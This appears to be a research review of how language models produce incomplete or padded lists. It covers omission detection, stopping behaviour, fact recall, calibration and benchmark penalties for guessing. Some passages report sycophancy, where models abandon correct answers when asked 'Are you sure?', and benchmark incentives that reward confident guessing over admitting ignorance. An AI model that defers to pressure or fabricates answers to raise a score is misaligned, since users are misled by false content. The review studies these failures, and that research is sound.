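| Reviewer | False words removed | Missing words restored | Words removed from a correct list | Words added to a correct list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 10% | 2.06 | 1.10 |
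| Qwen2.5 14B | 86% | 15% | 1.83 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86% | 38% | 1.09 | 5.46 |

The two smaller models caught false words six or seven times as often as they restored missing ones. The 72B model restored more, but it also added more than five words to the average list that needed none. The models also removed many correct words. The 7B model removed about two words from correct lists that had only three to eight.

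Finding a missing synonym depends on memory, so the team repeated the test with the visible words. The reviewer, GPT-5.1, could see the rule and all 15 candidates, so it only had to look for a word that fitted the rule but wasn't on the list. The next table compares how often GPT-5.1 found a planted error with how often it made the same kind of edit to a correct list.

| Task and planted error | Found the error | Made such an edit to a correct list | Difference |
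|---|---|---|---|
| Visible words, false inclusion | 94% | 64% | +30 points |
| Visible words, omission | 64% | 54% | +9 points |
| Synonyms, false inclusion | 86% | 65% | +20 points |
| Synonyms, omission | 57% | 84% | −27 points |

Subtracting false alarms from GPT-5.1's raw rates of finding omissions leaves little for the visible words (95% interval −1 to +20 points) and a negative figure for synonyms. Without this correction, the model looks fairly good at finding omissions.

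That subtraction is harsh, though, because GPT-5.1 had to name the missing word to get credit for an omission, while any addition to a correct list counted as a false alarm. A reviewer that added words at random would rarely match its 57% hit rate, so the negative figure doesn't mean that GPT-5.1 did worse than chance. Some of the synonyms counted as false may also be real ones that WordNet lacks.

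GPT-5.1 suggested additions to 84% of the synonym lists that were already complete by WordNet's standard. Even if it had suggested additions to every incomplete list, that would be only 1.2 times as often as for the complete ones. A suggestion is therefore very weak evidence that a list is incomplete. For the visible words, where the answer key is certain, the ratio could be at most 1.8. The team ran these reviews without extended reasoning, which had closed the gap on the listing task and might well help here too.

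Repeated reviews could also shift the balance of errors toward omissions, because they remove false items more reliably than they restore missing ones. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in a system that writes school test questions, where models drafted the answer keys and then reviewed them. False inclusions fell from round to round while omissions rose, ending at 33 false inclusions and 316 omissions. But an automated grader classified these errors, and when the team ran it again on the same questions of this type, it repeated only a quarter of its failing verdicts. The ratio of roughly ten to one is therefore unreliable, though a shift toward omissions is still plausible.

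### Noticing what is missing from a text

Omissions can be hard for a model to spot even when it has the missing text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked for the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and proposed software changes from GitHub. A simple program would find every missing line by comparing the two versions.

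The models did surprisingly poorly at this, though newer ones have largely solved two of the three parts. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) includes a rerun with Claude 4 Sonnet, which came out after the original test. The last row of the table gives the rerun's results, with a range for the software changes because two versions of the test code produced very different scores.

| Model | Poems (F1) | Numbers (F1) | Software changes (F1) |
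|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 48% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | 58% | 36% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 73% | 96% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 87% | 95% | 31% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (rerun) | 99% | 100% | 23–45% |

Fu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on other parts of the text as it processes each token. A deleted line leaves no token to draw on. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had removed something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score without reasoning rose from 67% to 83%, and two other models improved by 17 and 22 points.

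That result fits their explanation, but it would fit others too. The marker shows the model where to look and how many gaps there are, which would help almost any reader. Their comparison with inserted text has a similar weakness. Three models found almost every line the team had added to the poems, but those lines came from the Harry Potter books. A model could detect that they were out of place without comparing the two versions.

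*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used a more natural task. Some doctors now use software that turns a recorded consultation into a clinical note, and a second model may check the note against the transcript. The team made 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, and counted how often the checking model gave the flawed note the lower score (guessing would give 50%). Across eight ways of setting up the check, it did so in 79–94% of pairs when the error was something added or altered, but in only 50–63% when something was left out.

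Rewording the question or taking a vote didn't produce a usable check. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note worked better, because it replaced "Is anything missing?" with questions about specific facts. Still, the more sensitive of two versions flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 6%.

This remedy depends on having a transcript. With a closed-book list, the model would first have to list all the correct items, which it has already failed to do. Fox and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors who reviewed notes caught omissions about as often as other errors. So when the source is available, omissions aren't necessarily harder for people to find than other errors.

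### Treating a partial list as complete

Suppose a model lists twelve novels from Zola's cycle, and the user then asks whether *La Terre* is part of the cycle. The model might answer correctly from memory. But if it relies on the list in the conversation and makes the same closed-world assumption a reader might, treating the list as complete, it will wrongly answer no.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models make this assumption about lists in the prompt. In one example, the question is whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title, and the prompt contains a list of titles without that phrase. The right answer is "no" if the list is the official index for the whole conference, but "unknown" if it is the top 20 results of a keyword search.

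The main test had 2,500 such pairs, each with the same question and facts in both versions. Each cell in the table gives two error rates. The first is how often the model wrongly said "no" when the list didn't cover the whole question, and the second is how often it wrongly said "unknown" when the list did.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
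| With the rule explained | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
| With the rule and a self-check | 9% / 42% | 17% / 13% | 52% / 2% |

Without an explanation of the rule, all three models were more likely to treat a partial list as complete than to doubt a complete one. Asking them to check their answers had no consistent effect. It made Qwen much more cautious, including about complete lists, while Haiku and Gemma became more likely to answer no.

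The models did worst when the only sign that a list was partial was the type of source, such as search results. In the four main prompt conditions, they correctly answered "unknown" to between 0% and 28% of these questions. They did better with lists that fully covered a narrower topic than the question, such as an index of one section of the conference.

The same pattern appeared with real conference proceedings. When given an explanation of the rule and told to reason step by step, Haiku answered "unknown" for 98% of the lists that covered only one of the two collections in the question, but for 28% of the lists that contained only some of the titles from both.

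These models are small, and a larger one may do better. The lists also came from the testers, so the results don't show how a model treats a list it wrote itself. But a model's own list usually isn't labelled as complete or partial, and the models had the most trouble with unlabelled partial lists.

### "Is that all?" and "Are you sure?"

No one seems to have published a study in which researchers asked a model "Is that all?" after it listed items from memory, then checked every addition against a full answer key. The closest evidence comes from the synonym reviews by Chen and colleagues, who invited additions in the prompt without claiming that anything was missing.

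Those results give a rough estimate of the share of additions that were correct. Qwen 72B restored 38% of the two words missing from each list, or 0.75 words per list. If it also added 5.46 wrong words per list, as it did to complete lists, about 12% of its additions were correct. The same calculation gives 20% for the 14B model and 15% for the 7B model. The true figures may be somewhat higher, since WordNet lacks some real synonyms.

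GPT-4 did far better when Wen and colleagues asked it for more answers, and about 60% of its late answers were correct. But their questions often had dozens of correct answers, so many were still available, whereas the synonym lists lacked only two words. An addition is more likely to be correct when the list is far from complete, but the user doesn't know how complete it is.

On a long list, the model may also suggest an item already on it. In *Attention Overflow* (2024), GPT-4o and five other models had to guess the one item missing from a list. Most did fairly well on sequences of fewer than 128 numbers. With more than 256 items, all six became less accurate and repeated listed items much more often.

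Developers already use a version of "Is that all?" to extract facts from documents. Because a single pass tends to miss facts in dense text, the software described in *post-graph-rag* (2026) shows the model the facts it has already found in a passage and asks only for the ones it missed. This is more likely to work than asking again about a list from memory, because the model can reread the passage.

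Asking a model to look again can still bring in many more false items than true ones. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) reports on models that reviewed 30 documents for errors, rather than looking for items missing from a list. In the most productive version, the second round found 0.43 more real errors per document and raised 4.47 more false alarms. The paper puts the ratio at four or five false alarms for each real error, but these averages give about ten. Recall rose from 53% to 62%, while precision fell from 30% to 17%.

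"Are you sure?" is a different kind of question because it suggests that the answer is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that, on questions with a single answer, GPT-4 changed 32% of its answers when asked this, and Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, changed 86%. Models were more likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. GPT-4's average confidence was 98.9% for both its first and second sets of answers.

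The wording of these tests makes the results harder to interpret. One prompt reproduced in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) includes "I think you are wrong are you sure?" and a demand for the correct answer. A model that then changes its answer may have found a mistake, or it may be deferring to the user. Both models in the 2023 results are also long out of date. A list gives a model more ways to respond, since it can add items, remove them or both. If a model drops *Germinal* after such a question, the user still has to check whether the novel belongs.

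## How a model recalls answers and why it stops

A model's list of the novels in Zola's Rougon-Macquart cycle may omit *La Terre* because the model never learned that the novel belongs to the cycle, because it learned this but couldn't recall it, or because it stopped too soon. The list looks the same in each case, but asking for more titles can help if the model stopped too soon and not if it never learned that *La Terre* belongs.

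### How a model finds the next item

In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) traced what happens inside two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, as they write a list of three items. The researchers asked the models for cities in a country, songs by a performer or films with an actor, and studied only the answers in which all three items were correct.

| Question | Subjects tried | Llama, all three correct | Mistral, all three correct |
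|---|---|---|---|
| Cities in a country | 168 | 122 | 116 |
| Songs by a performer | 2,077 | 261 | 206 |
| Films with an actor | 8,790 | 1,285 | 965 |

The low success rates for songs and films are partly due to strict marking. For example, "Mission: Impossible" counted as wrong if the answer key had "Mission: Impossible - Fallout".

Both models process text through 32 layers, each with two main parts. One, attention, brings information from earlier tokens to the current position. The other, a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works only on the current position, and earlier research suggests that it supplies many of the stored facts. After the last layer, the model turns the combined result into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Yan and Jia applied this final step to each part's output separately to see which tokens that part made more or less likely.

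In one sample answer, Llama lists Ed Sheeran's "Shape of You", "Thinking Out Loud" and "Photograph". Averaged over both models and all three kinds of question, the process for the third item works like this:

1. In the middle layers, attention copies the performer's name to the position where the next song will go.
2. From the middle layers onward, the MLPs raise the scores of all three songs, including the two already on the list.
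3. From about layer 28, attention to the two listed songs lowers their scores, and the MLPs lower them further.
4. In the last few layers, both parts raise the scores of the songs again, most of all "Photograph", which comes out on top.

The model recalls the candidate songs again for each item and rules out the ones it has already written, so it doesn't need a record of which songs are left.

Yan and Jia tested this account by adding random noise to the performer's name or to the earlier answers, then restoring the models' normal activity in one place at a time. Restoring it in the most important places raised the probability of the right answer by about 0.55, so the models rely heavily on both the name and the earlier answers.

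They also blocked attention from the current position to the earlier answers to see how this changed what the MLPs did. As expected, the MLPs used the earlier answers to avoid repetition. Surprisingly, they also used them to raise the scores of new answers, though they relied more on the performer's name for this. Listing one song therefore seems to help the model recall the next.

The evidence that models raise the score of every candidate answer is weaker than it sounds. Yan and Jia tracked only the three songs that the model went on to list, so we don't know whether it also raised the scores of Ed Sheeran's other songs. They also tracked only the first token of each title. Another sample answer includes *The Devil Wears Prada* and *The Iron Lady*, which both start with "The", so this method can't distinguish raising one title's score from lowering the other's.

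Three items is also a very short list. GPT-4 repeated several items in its much longer list of foods, so ruling out earlier answers may work less well on long lists.

Yan and Jia did not examine how models stop listing answers. Every prompt asked for three items, so the models didn't need to detect when they had run out of answers. The measurements for each item also started after the model had written that item's number, such as "3.", by which point it had already continued the list.

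Their account may not explain how a model ends a numbered list, because the model chooses between stopping and writing the next number before it has to produce another title. If it were choosing between stopping and another title, the stop token might win by default once every title it can recall had been ruled out, since no candidate would have a high score. To stop before writing the next number, the model would need some sign at that point that no good candidates remain. These experiments don't show whether it has one.

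### A fixed chance of stopping

The formula that Chen and colleagues give for the probability of a list combines the choice of items with the decision to stop. It is useful to separate the two completely. Let sᵢ be the chance that the model stops after i items, and qᵢ the chance that it picks a particular item i if it continues. For a list of k items, assuming that the model always writes at least one,

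p(list) = q₁ × (1 − s₁)q₂ × (1 − s₂)q₃ × … × (1 − sₖ₋₁)qₖ × sₖ

The model's knowledge affects the q terms because it determines which items are likely, but it need not affect the s terms. For example, if the chance of stopping is 5% after every item, a list has exactly k items with probability 0.95ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.05, and the average length is 1/0.05 = 20 items, regardless of what the model knows.

The lengths vary widely around that average. About 40% of lists have ten items or fewer, and 13% have more than forty. The next table shows how often such a model would stop in the right place if it always gave its correct items first.

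| Correct items the model knows | Stops early | Stops in the right place | Runs on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.5% | 4.1% | 77.4% |
| 14 | 48.7% | 2.6% | 48.8% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.03% | 0.6% |

So the same tendency makes a model that knows few answers keep going after it runs out, and a model that knows many stop early. Even a small chance of stopping after each item matters on a long list. If that chance is 1%, a model that knows 100 items would reach the last one only 37% of the time.

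These figures assume that the software picks each token by a weighted random draw. If it always picks the most likely token instead, as Yan and Jia set it to do, a 5% chance of stopping is never enough to end the list, which continues until it reaches the operator's length limit. The same model could therefore stop early or run on, depending on this setting.

If a model could detect when it had run out of answers, its chance of stopping would be low before that point and high afterwards. For example, a model with a 1% chance of stopping after each of the first thirteen items and a 90% chance after the fourteenth would stop at exactly fourteen 79% of the time. The models that Prato and colleagues trained on diaries learned something like this, although numbered entries made it easier. With an open model, a tester can read the stopping probability after every item and check whether it jumps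 when the model runs out of answers.

Real models probably don't have a constant chance of stopping. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times, most of its answers had about 21 or 38 facts. A constant chance would have spread the lengths much more evenly, so something must make stopping more likely at particular points.

### What else sets the length

Before a model writes the first word of an answer, its internal activity contains some information about how long the answer will be. In *How Much is Left?* (2026), Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a number from internal activity, on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For quiz questions, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B misjudged the answer's length by 44 tokens on average, compared with 58 for always guessing the median length. On school maths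 problems, a formula that used only the length and wording of the prompt achieved about half of the probe's improvement over guessing the median.

The estimate can also change partway through an answer. When another model, Qwen3-4B, wrote "Wait" in the middle of a maths solution, the estimated remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average. This could mean the solution needed more work, or only that the probe responds to that word. Adding the probe's direction to Llama's internal activity made its maths answers longer, and subtracting it made them shorter, so the direction seems to influence length as well as reflect it.

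*LARFT* (2026), a study of how models follow length instructions, reports that the amount of text written so far can also be read from a model's activity, from the second layer onward. But models seem poor at reporting such information themselves. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), models that had not been fine-tuned predicted the length of their own answers about as well as chance, and most fine-tuned models did only slightly better.

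All these probes measure the length of text. They could be much more informative about list questions if the length they predict before the model writes the first title rose with the number of titles the model had learned, but no one seems to have tested this.

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) describes a mechanism that tracks how close a text is to a target length set in the prompt. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences with a set number of words and a set last word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". Three attention heads (separate units within attention) became more active as the sentence approached the target. When the researchers inserted internal activity from a prompt with a lower target, the model became likely to write the last word at the lower length instead.

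The model also inferred unstated target lengths. After two random strings of equal length, it predicted a third of about the same length. The researchers then replaced the model's activity at the ends of the first two strings, which had 30 to 50 characters, with activity from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length.

If models treat lists in the same way, the length of one list in a conversation could affect the length of the next. The length of GPT-4's first list of Australian animals, for example, might have influenced how many it added when Wen and colleagues asked for more. But Dunefsky and colleagues studied words and characters rather than items recalled from memory, so this is only a plausible extension of their result.

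**List lengths in training text.** A model that has read thousands of top-ten lists could easily learn that lists tend to end at ten. The closest evidence comes from *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020), which studied much older models, including some trained on artificial languages of nested brackets. The models struggled with texts longer than those in training, which suggested that they judged when to stop largely by position in the text. The paper proposes that a better model might work through a checklist of what it still has to cover.

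No one seems to have directly compared the lengths of lists in a large model's training text with the lengths of the lists it writes. This comparison would be possible for a model such as Olmo, whose training data is public.

**Habits from later training.** After pretraining, developers usually train a model further on example answers. In *LongWriter* (2024), models fine-tuned on answers of at most 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words could write no more than about 600, 900 and 1,800 words respectively. Most lists are far shorter than this, so such a limit would rarely end one, but the experiment shows that the examples, rather than the task, can determine where a model stops.

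The evidence on lists themselves is less clear. *ListQA* compared models before and after instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. The table shows how often the models listed fewer than three items, although every answer key had at least three.

| Model | Before tuning | After tuning | After tuning, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.6% | 29.0% | 11.8% |
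| Qwen 3.5 35B | 10.2% | 20.2% | 0.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 6.3% | 11.0% | 0.3% |

Tuning appears to make short lists more common, but the comparison isn't fair. The prompts for the untuned models included five worked examples, which showed how long a list should be, while the prompts for the tuned models included none. The team also assigned each badly formatted answer only one type of error, so the many other errors the untuned models made may have hidden short lists.

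The last two columns are more informative because they compare the same tuned models. Reasoning nearly eliminated very short lists from both Qwen models and raised their F1, so the models could recall more answers than those lists contained. But the rate of very short lists from Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at about 12%.

There is no good evidence that models prefer to end lists at round numbers, and studies of related tasks disagree. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) tested how well models count the items in a list they are shown. For every model, more than half of the wrong counts were multiples of 10. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), however, instruction-tuned models avoided round numbers when asked to pick a number, while untuned models did not.

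Neither task involves deciding when to end a list. GPT-4o-mini often gave exactly 10 facts about a subject, but the prompt had mentioned that number. A tester could ask hundreds of list questions without mentioning a number and check whether the list lengths cluster at 10 and 20.

### Facts learned in one direction

A model may also leave out an item because the question reverses the order in which its training text gave the information. An encyclopedia article about a writer usually gives her name first, then her birthplace, books and causes, whereas a request for female Victorian writers concerned with social reform gives the cause and requires the model to recall the names.

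Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested the effect of this difference with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a name, followed by a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models on all the biographies and on questions and answers about half of the people, then asked the models the same kinds of questions about the other half.

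When the training text included several versions of each biography with the sentences in different orders, the models correctly answered more than 96% of questions such as where a person was born. But when the question gave all six details and asked only for a first name, their accuracy was close to zero. Larger models and more data didn't help. Accuracy rose only when the researchers changed the biographies to put some of the details before the name.

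They found a similar pattern in GPT-4. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time but the previous one only 0.8% of the time. A shorter version of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) also reports a test on 4,779 celebrities. GPT-4 gave the right birth date for 99% of the names, but named only 42% of the people correctly from their birth date, birthplace and occupation. GPT-4o still failed on examples of this kind in October 2024.

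The biographies are stronger evidence because the team controlled the models' training data. GPT-4 may have been trained on some of the celebrity facts in both directions, which would help explain why it got 42% of the names right rather than almost none.

This problem should affect some list questions much more than others. Many web pages name the Rougon-Macquart cycle and then list its novels, so a request for the novels follows the order of the text. A request for capitals with more than two official languages doesn't follow that order, because most of the relevant text starts with a country. GPT-4's switch to alphabetical order in its list of capitals may have been a way around this. Going through the countries one at a time turns one hard question into many easier ones, such as how many official languages Albania has.

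GPT-4 used a similar method to find the Bible verse before a given one. It wrote down the verse's number, subtracted one, and recalled the verse with that number. This works because the numbers appear both before and after the verses in online text. Most sets of facts are not numbered this way.

### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

The direction of a question is one reason why a model may fail to recall something it has learned. Calderon and colleagues measured how common such failures are in general. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original text leading up to that fact, 116 words on average, and tested recall with questions that left this text out. Models answered each recall question eight times with reasoning and eight times without, and passed if more than half of the gradable answers were right.

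The researchers then sorted the facts into five groups:

- The model had not stored the fact and could not answer the questions.
- It had stored the fact but could not recall it, even with reasoning.
- It had stored the fact and could recall it directly.
- It had stored the fact but could recall it only with reasoning.
- It had failed the storage test but could answer with reasoning, perhaps by working the answer out from other facts.

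GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all the facts, and reasoning cut the share they failed to recall from 26–34% to 11–12%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had neither stored nor worked out fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. But failures to recall stored facts were more common in larger models, reaching 33% even with reasoning.

Facts from little-read pages were especially hard to recall. The table gives the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

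| Measure | Least-read fifth of pages | Most-read fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% |

Reasoning also made the direction of the question matter less. Without it, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it reversed that order. With reasoning, the gap shrank from nine points to two. The gap was much smaller than in the experiment with invented people, probably because facts about real people and places often appear online in both directions.

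Most of the evidence suggests that reasoning helps models recall facts they have stored, rather than work out answers they never learned. In models built for reasoning, it recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. The facts also didn't need several steps of deduction. Reasoning made the models' eight answers more consistent, so the improvement didn't come from lucky guesses.

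A model is therefore most likely to leave obscure items off a list, and a reader is also least likely to notice that those are missing. The chance of an omission also grows with the length of the list. If a model recalled each of twenty titles independently at the 84.6% rate in the table, it would produce the full list less than 4% of the time. Models should do better than this on real lists, because one title can help the model recall the next, and because Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as recalled only if the model passed all four questions.

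Failures of this kind may also partly explain why models did better on *ListQA* when they were given the source page. It's hard to say how much, because the *ListQA* answers came from tables, often about recent years, while Calderon and colleagues used facts from running text.

### Telling the causes apart

More than one cause can affect the same list, and a single answer rarely shows which ones. The table gives the sign a tester could look for with each cause, using Zola's novels as the example.

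| Cause | Sign |
|---|---|
| The model never stored the item | It can't supply *La Terre* even when given the original text up to the title |
| It stored the item but can't recall it | Repeated requests don't produce *La Terre*, but reasoning or the original text up to the title does |
| It learned the fact in the other direction | It can say which cycle *La Terre* belongs to, but leaves it off the list |
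| It has a similar chance of stopping after every item | The length varies widely between runs, and asking for more brings correct titles |
| It has a habit of writing lists of a certain length | Its lists on unrelated topics have similar lengths |
| It takes the length from the prompt | The length changes when a number or an earlier list in the prompt changes |
| It fails to rule out earlier answers | Titles appear twice, perhaps in slightly different forms |

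## How running out of answers leads to false ones, and how to detect it

A model that has given its last correct answer can stop, repeat itself or write something false. To stop in the right place, it has to detect that it has run out, and its training has to favour stopping over guessing. Most of the evidence on both points comes from questions with a single answer.

### Questions that a model can answer in part

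Studies usually split questions into answerable and unanswerable ones. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) is an early example. Its dataset, SelfAware, pairs five kinds of unanswerable question with similar answerable ones. The paper tested 20 models, including GPT-3, by checking whether their replies expressed uncertainty. The models could pick out the unanswerable questions to some extent, and instruction tuning and examples in the prompt helped, but people did considerably better.

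Labelling each question answerable or unanswerable makes marking easy, because the right response is either to answer or to decline, but list questions rarely fit either label. A model that knows fourteen of Zola's twenty Rougon-Macquart novels should name those fourteen and say it can't name the rest. Labelling the question answerable gives the model no credit for declining to go further, while labelling it unanswerable counts the fourteen correct titles against it.

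A question that nobody can answer is also different from one that a particular model can't answer. Anyone with an encyclopedia can find the six missing novels, but a model that is very good at identifying questions nobody can answer could still fail to detect that it can't recall *La Terre*.

Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, graded answers to partly answerable questions one part at a time. Each question had three parts, and the model received documents that often covered only one or two of them. It was supposed to answer those parts and make no claim about the others. Lists need the same kind of grading, but they are harder to grade because a list question doesn't name the missing items the way a three-part question states its parts.

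### Whether models know what they know

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that large language models were often well calibrated: the confidence they assigned to an answer roughly matched how often it was right. Larger models were better calibrated. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) cites a later study that found this result didn't hold for some popular open models, and another that found models struggle to express their uncertainty in words. Later training can also damage calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

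*Do frontier LLMs know what they know* uses a newer test, the Delegate Game. A model either answers each question or passes it to a teammate whose record on similar questions it has seen, and it is never asked how confident it is. The team aims to get as many right as possible, so a model that can tell which questions it would get wrong should pass those on.

Eight of the eleven models did better than chance on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions that require reasoning, but only two did so on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without options. This is discouraging for list questions, since recalling a novel's title is much more like answering a SimpleQA question.

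The two sets of questions differ in format as well as subject, so the researchers also tested each set in the other's format. Several models that had failed on the factual questions succeeded once they could see four possible answers, and most did worse on the science questions without the options. Much of the difference therefore came from having options to recognise, which a model writing a list from memory doesn't have.

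Some models also failed because they chose to answer too many questions (GPT-4o) or too few (Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet). To separate this habit from self-knowledge, the researchers measured the correlation between a model's choice to answer a question and whether it had answered that question correctly beforehand. By this measure, most models showed some self-knowledge on all four sets of questions, including the short factual ones. The highest correlation was 0.32, where 1 would be perfect, and part of that may have come from clues such as question length.

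Suppose half of the titles a model is considering are correct, and it keeps half of all the titles. With a correlation of 0.32, 66% of the titles it kept would be correct, as would 34% of those it dropped. The model would do better than chance, but about a third of its list would still be wrong.

The claim "These are all I know" is also a prediction about what the model would write if asked again. The same researchers tested this kind of prediction by telling models that their earlier answer to a multiple-choice question was wrong, without showing them that answer, and asking for a different one. Newer models changed their answers more often than when the prompt said only that the answer had been lost. But Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3 also answered more randomly, which would produce changes even if they couldn't anticipate their own answers. The evidence that models can anticipate them is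 therefore weak.

Users usually see only the wording of an answer, which is a poor guide to whether it is correct. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models expressed doubt in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, and 40.2% of the answers that expressed no doubt were wrong. If someone took a wrong answer and a right one at random and guessed that the one that expressed more doubt was wrong, tossing a coin for ties, they would be correct 56% of the time.

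### When one more guess pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because most tests reward it. They reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance, so training models to do well on these tests also trains them to guess.

The same reasoning applies to one more item on a list. Let p be the probability that the item is correct. If the score counts correct items and ignores errors, adding the item raises the expected score by p, so it always pays. If the score also subtracts a point for each false item, the expected change is

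p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

which is positive only if p is above 50%. If the score subtracts λ points for each false item, guessing pays when p > λ/(1 + λ).

Kalai and colleagues suggest choosing the confidence threshold t first, stating it in the prompt, and setting the penalty to t/(1 − t). The penalty is then 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% (although the paper prints 2), and 9 for 90%.

Suppose the model that has listed fourteen Zola titles has six more candidates, each less likely to be correct than the last. The table shows how adding each one would change its expected score.

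| Chance that the title is correct | Errors ignored | One point off per error | Nine points off per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +0.70 | +0.40 | −2.0 |
| 55% | +0.55 | +0.10 | −3.5 |
| 40% | +0.40 | −0.20 | −5.0 |
| 25% | +0.25 | −0.50 | −6.5 |
| 10% | +0.10 | −0.80 | −8.0 |
| 5% | +0.05 | −0.90 | −8.5 |

If there is no penalty for errors, the model should add all six titles, of which about two will be correct and four false. With a one-point penalty for each false title, it should add only two, and with a nine-point penalty it should add none. F1 falls between the first two rules. A model that has listed fourteen of twenty correct titles and no false ones has an F1 of 0.82, so by the rule worked out for *ListQA*, adding a guess raises the expected F1 if the guess has more than a 41% chance of being correct.

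A penalty can teach a model to stop in the right place only if the model can estimate p. A model that gives every title a 90% chance of being correct will add all six under the one-point rule. Under the penalty, a model that stops silently also scores as well as one that tells the reader the list is incomplete.

The argument proves that guessing is the best strategy under this kind of scoring, but it doesn't show how much of any particular model's guessing comes from benchmarks. Benchmarks can't be the whole cause, because models guess before anyone has trained them to do well on tests. Ivgi and colleagues prompted Pythia models, which had only been pretrained, to list items such as the manga of an invented artist. The models never declined to answer. Those with fewer than a billion parameters made up about 15% of their answers, and larger ones made up over 30%. The smaller models repeated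 themselves more often.

Kalai and colleagues give a separate explanation for errors at this stage. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. They prove that a calibrated model's error rate on such facts will be at least about as high as the share that appeared only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays appeared only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The incentives explain why these errors persist through later training, which could have taught the model to decline to answer.

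### A test that subtracts a point for each error

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, applied the one-point penalty to 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The questions have short answers, and the models can't search. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and says that declining is better than being wrong. The score is

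100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

Partly correct answers and refusals count as zero. The team also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of incorrect answers among the questions the model did not get right. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have declined, so it can be high even if most of its answers are correct.

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero at first, and a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%.

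Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its *AA-Omniscience* test in October 2026. It removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. Before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were added to the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

The penalty reverses the order of two of these models. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, so its score of 46 means it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Claude is therefore nine points ahead on accuracy but eight points behind once wrong answers are penalized.

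Other recent models also combine wide knowledge with frequent guessing. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, but reports hallucination rates of 59% for Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the earlier leaderboard, 4%, so a capable model can mostly avoid guessing when the prompt invites it to decline.

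These rates might carry over to lists. Suppose a model has run out of titles, and each chance to add another works like a new question, which it answers with a false title at its usual hallucination rate. GPT-6.2 Astra would then add 1.4 false titles on average before stopping, and Gemini 4 Argon would add 0.04. No one seems to have tested this, and a model that has just written fourteen titles may be more likely to write a fifteenth than to answer an isolated question.

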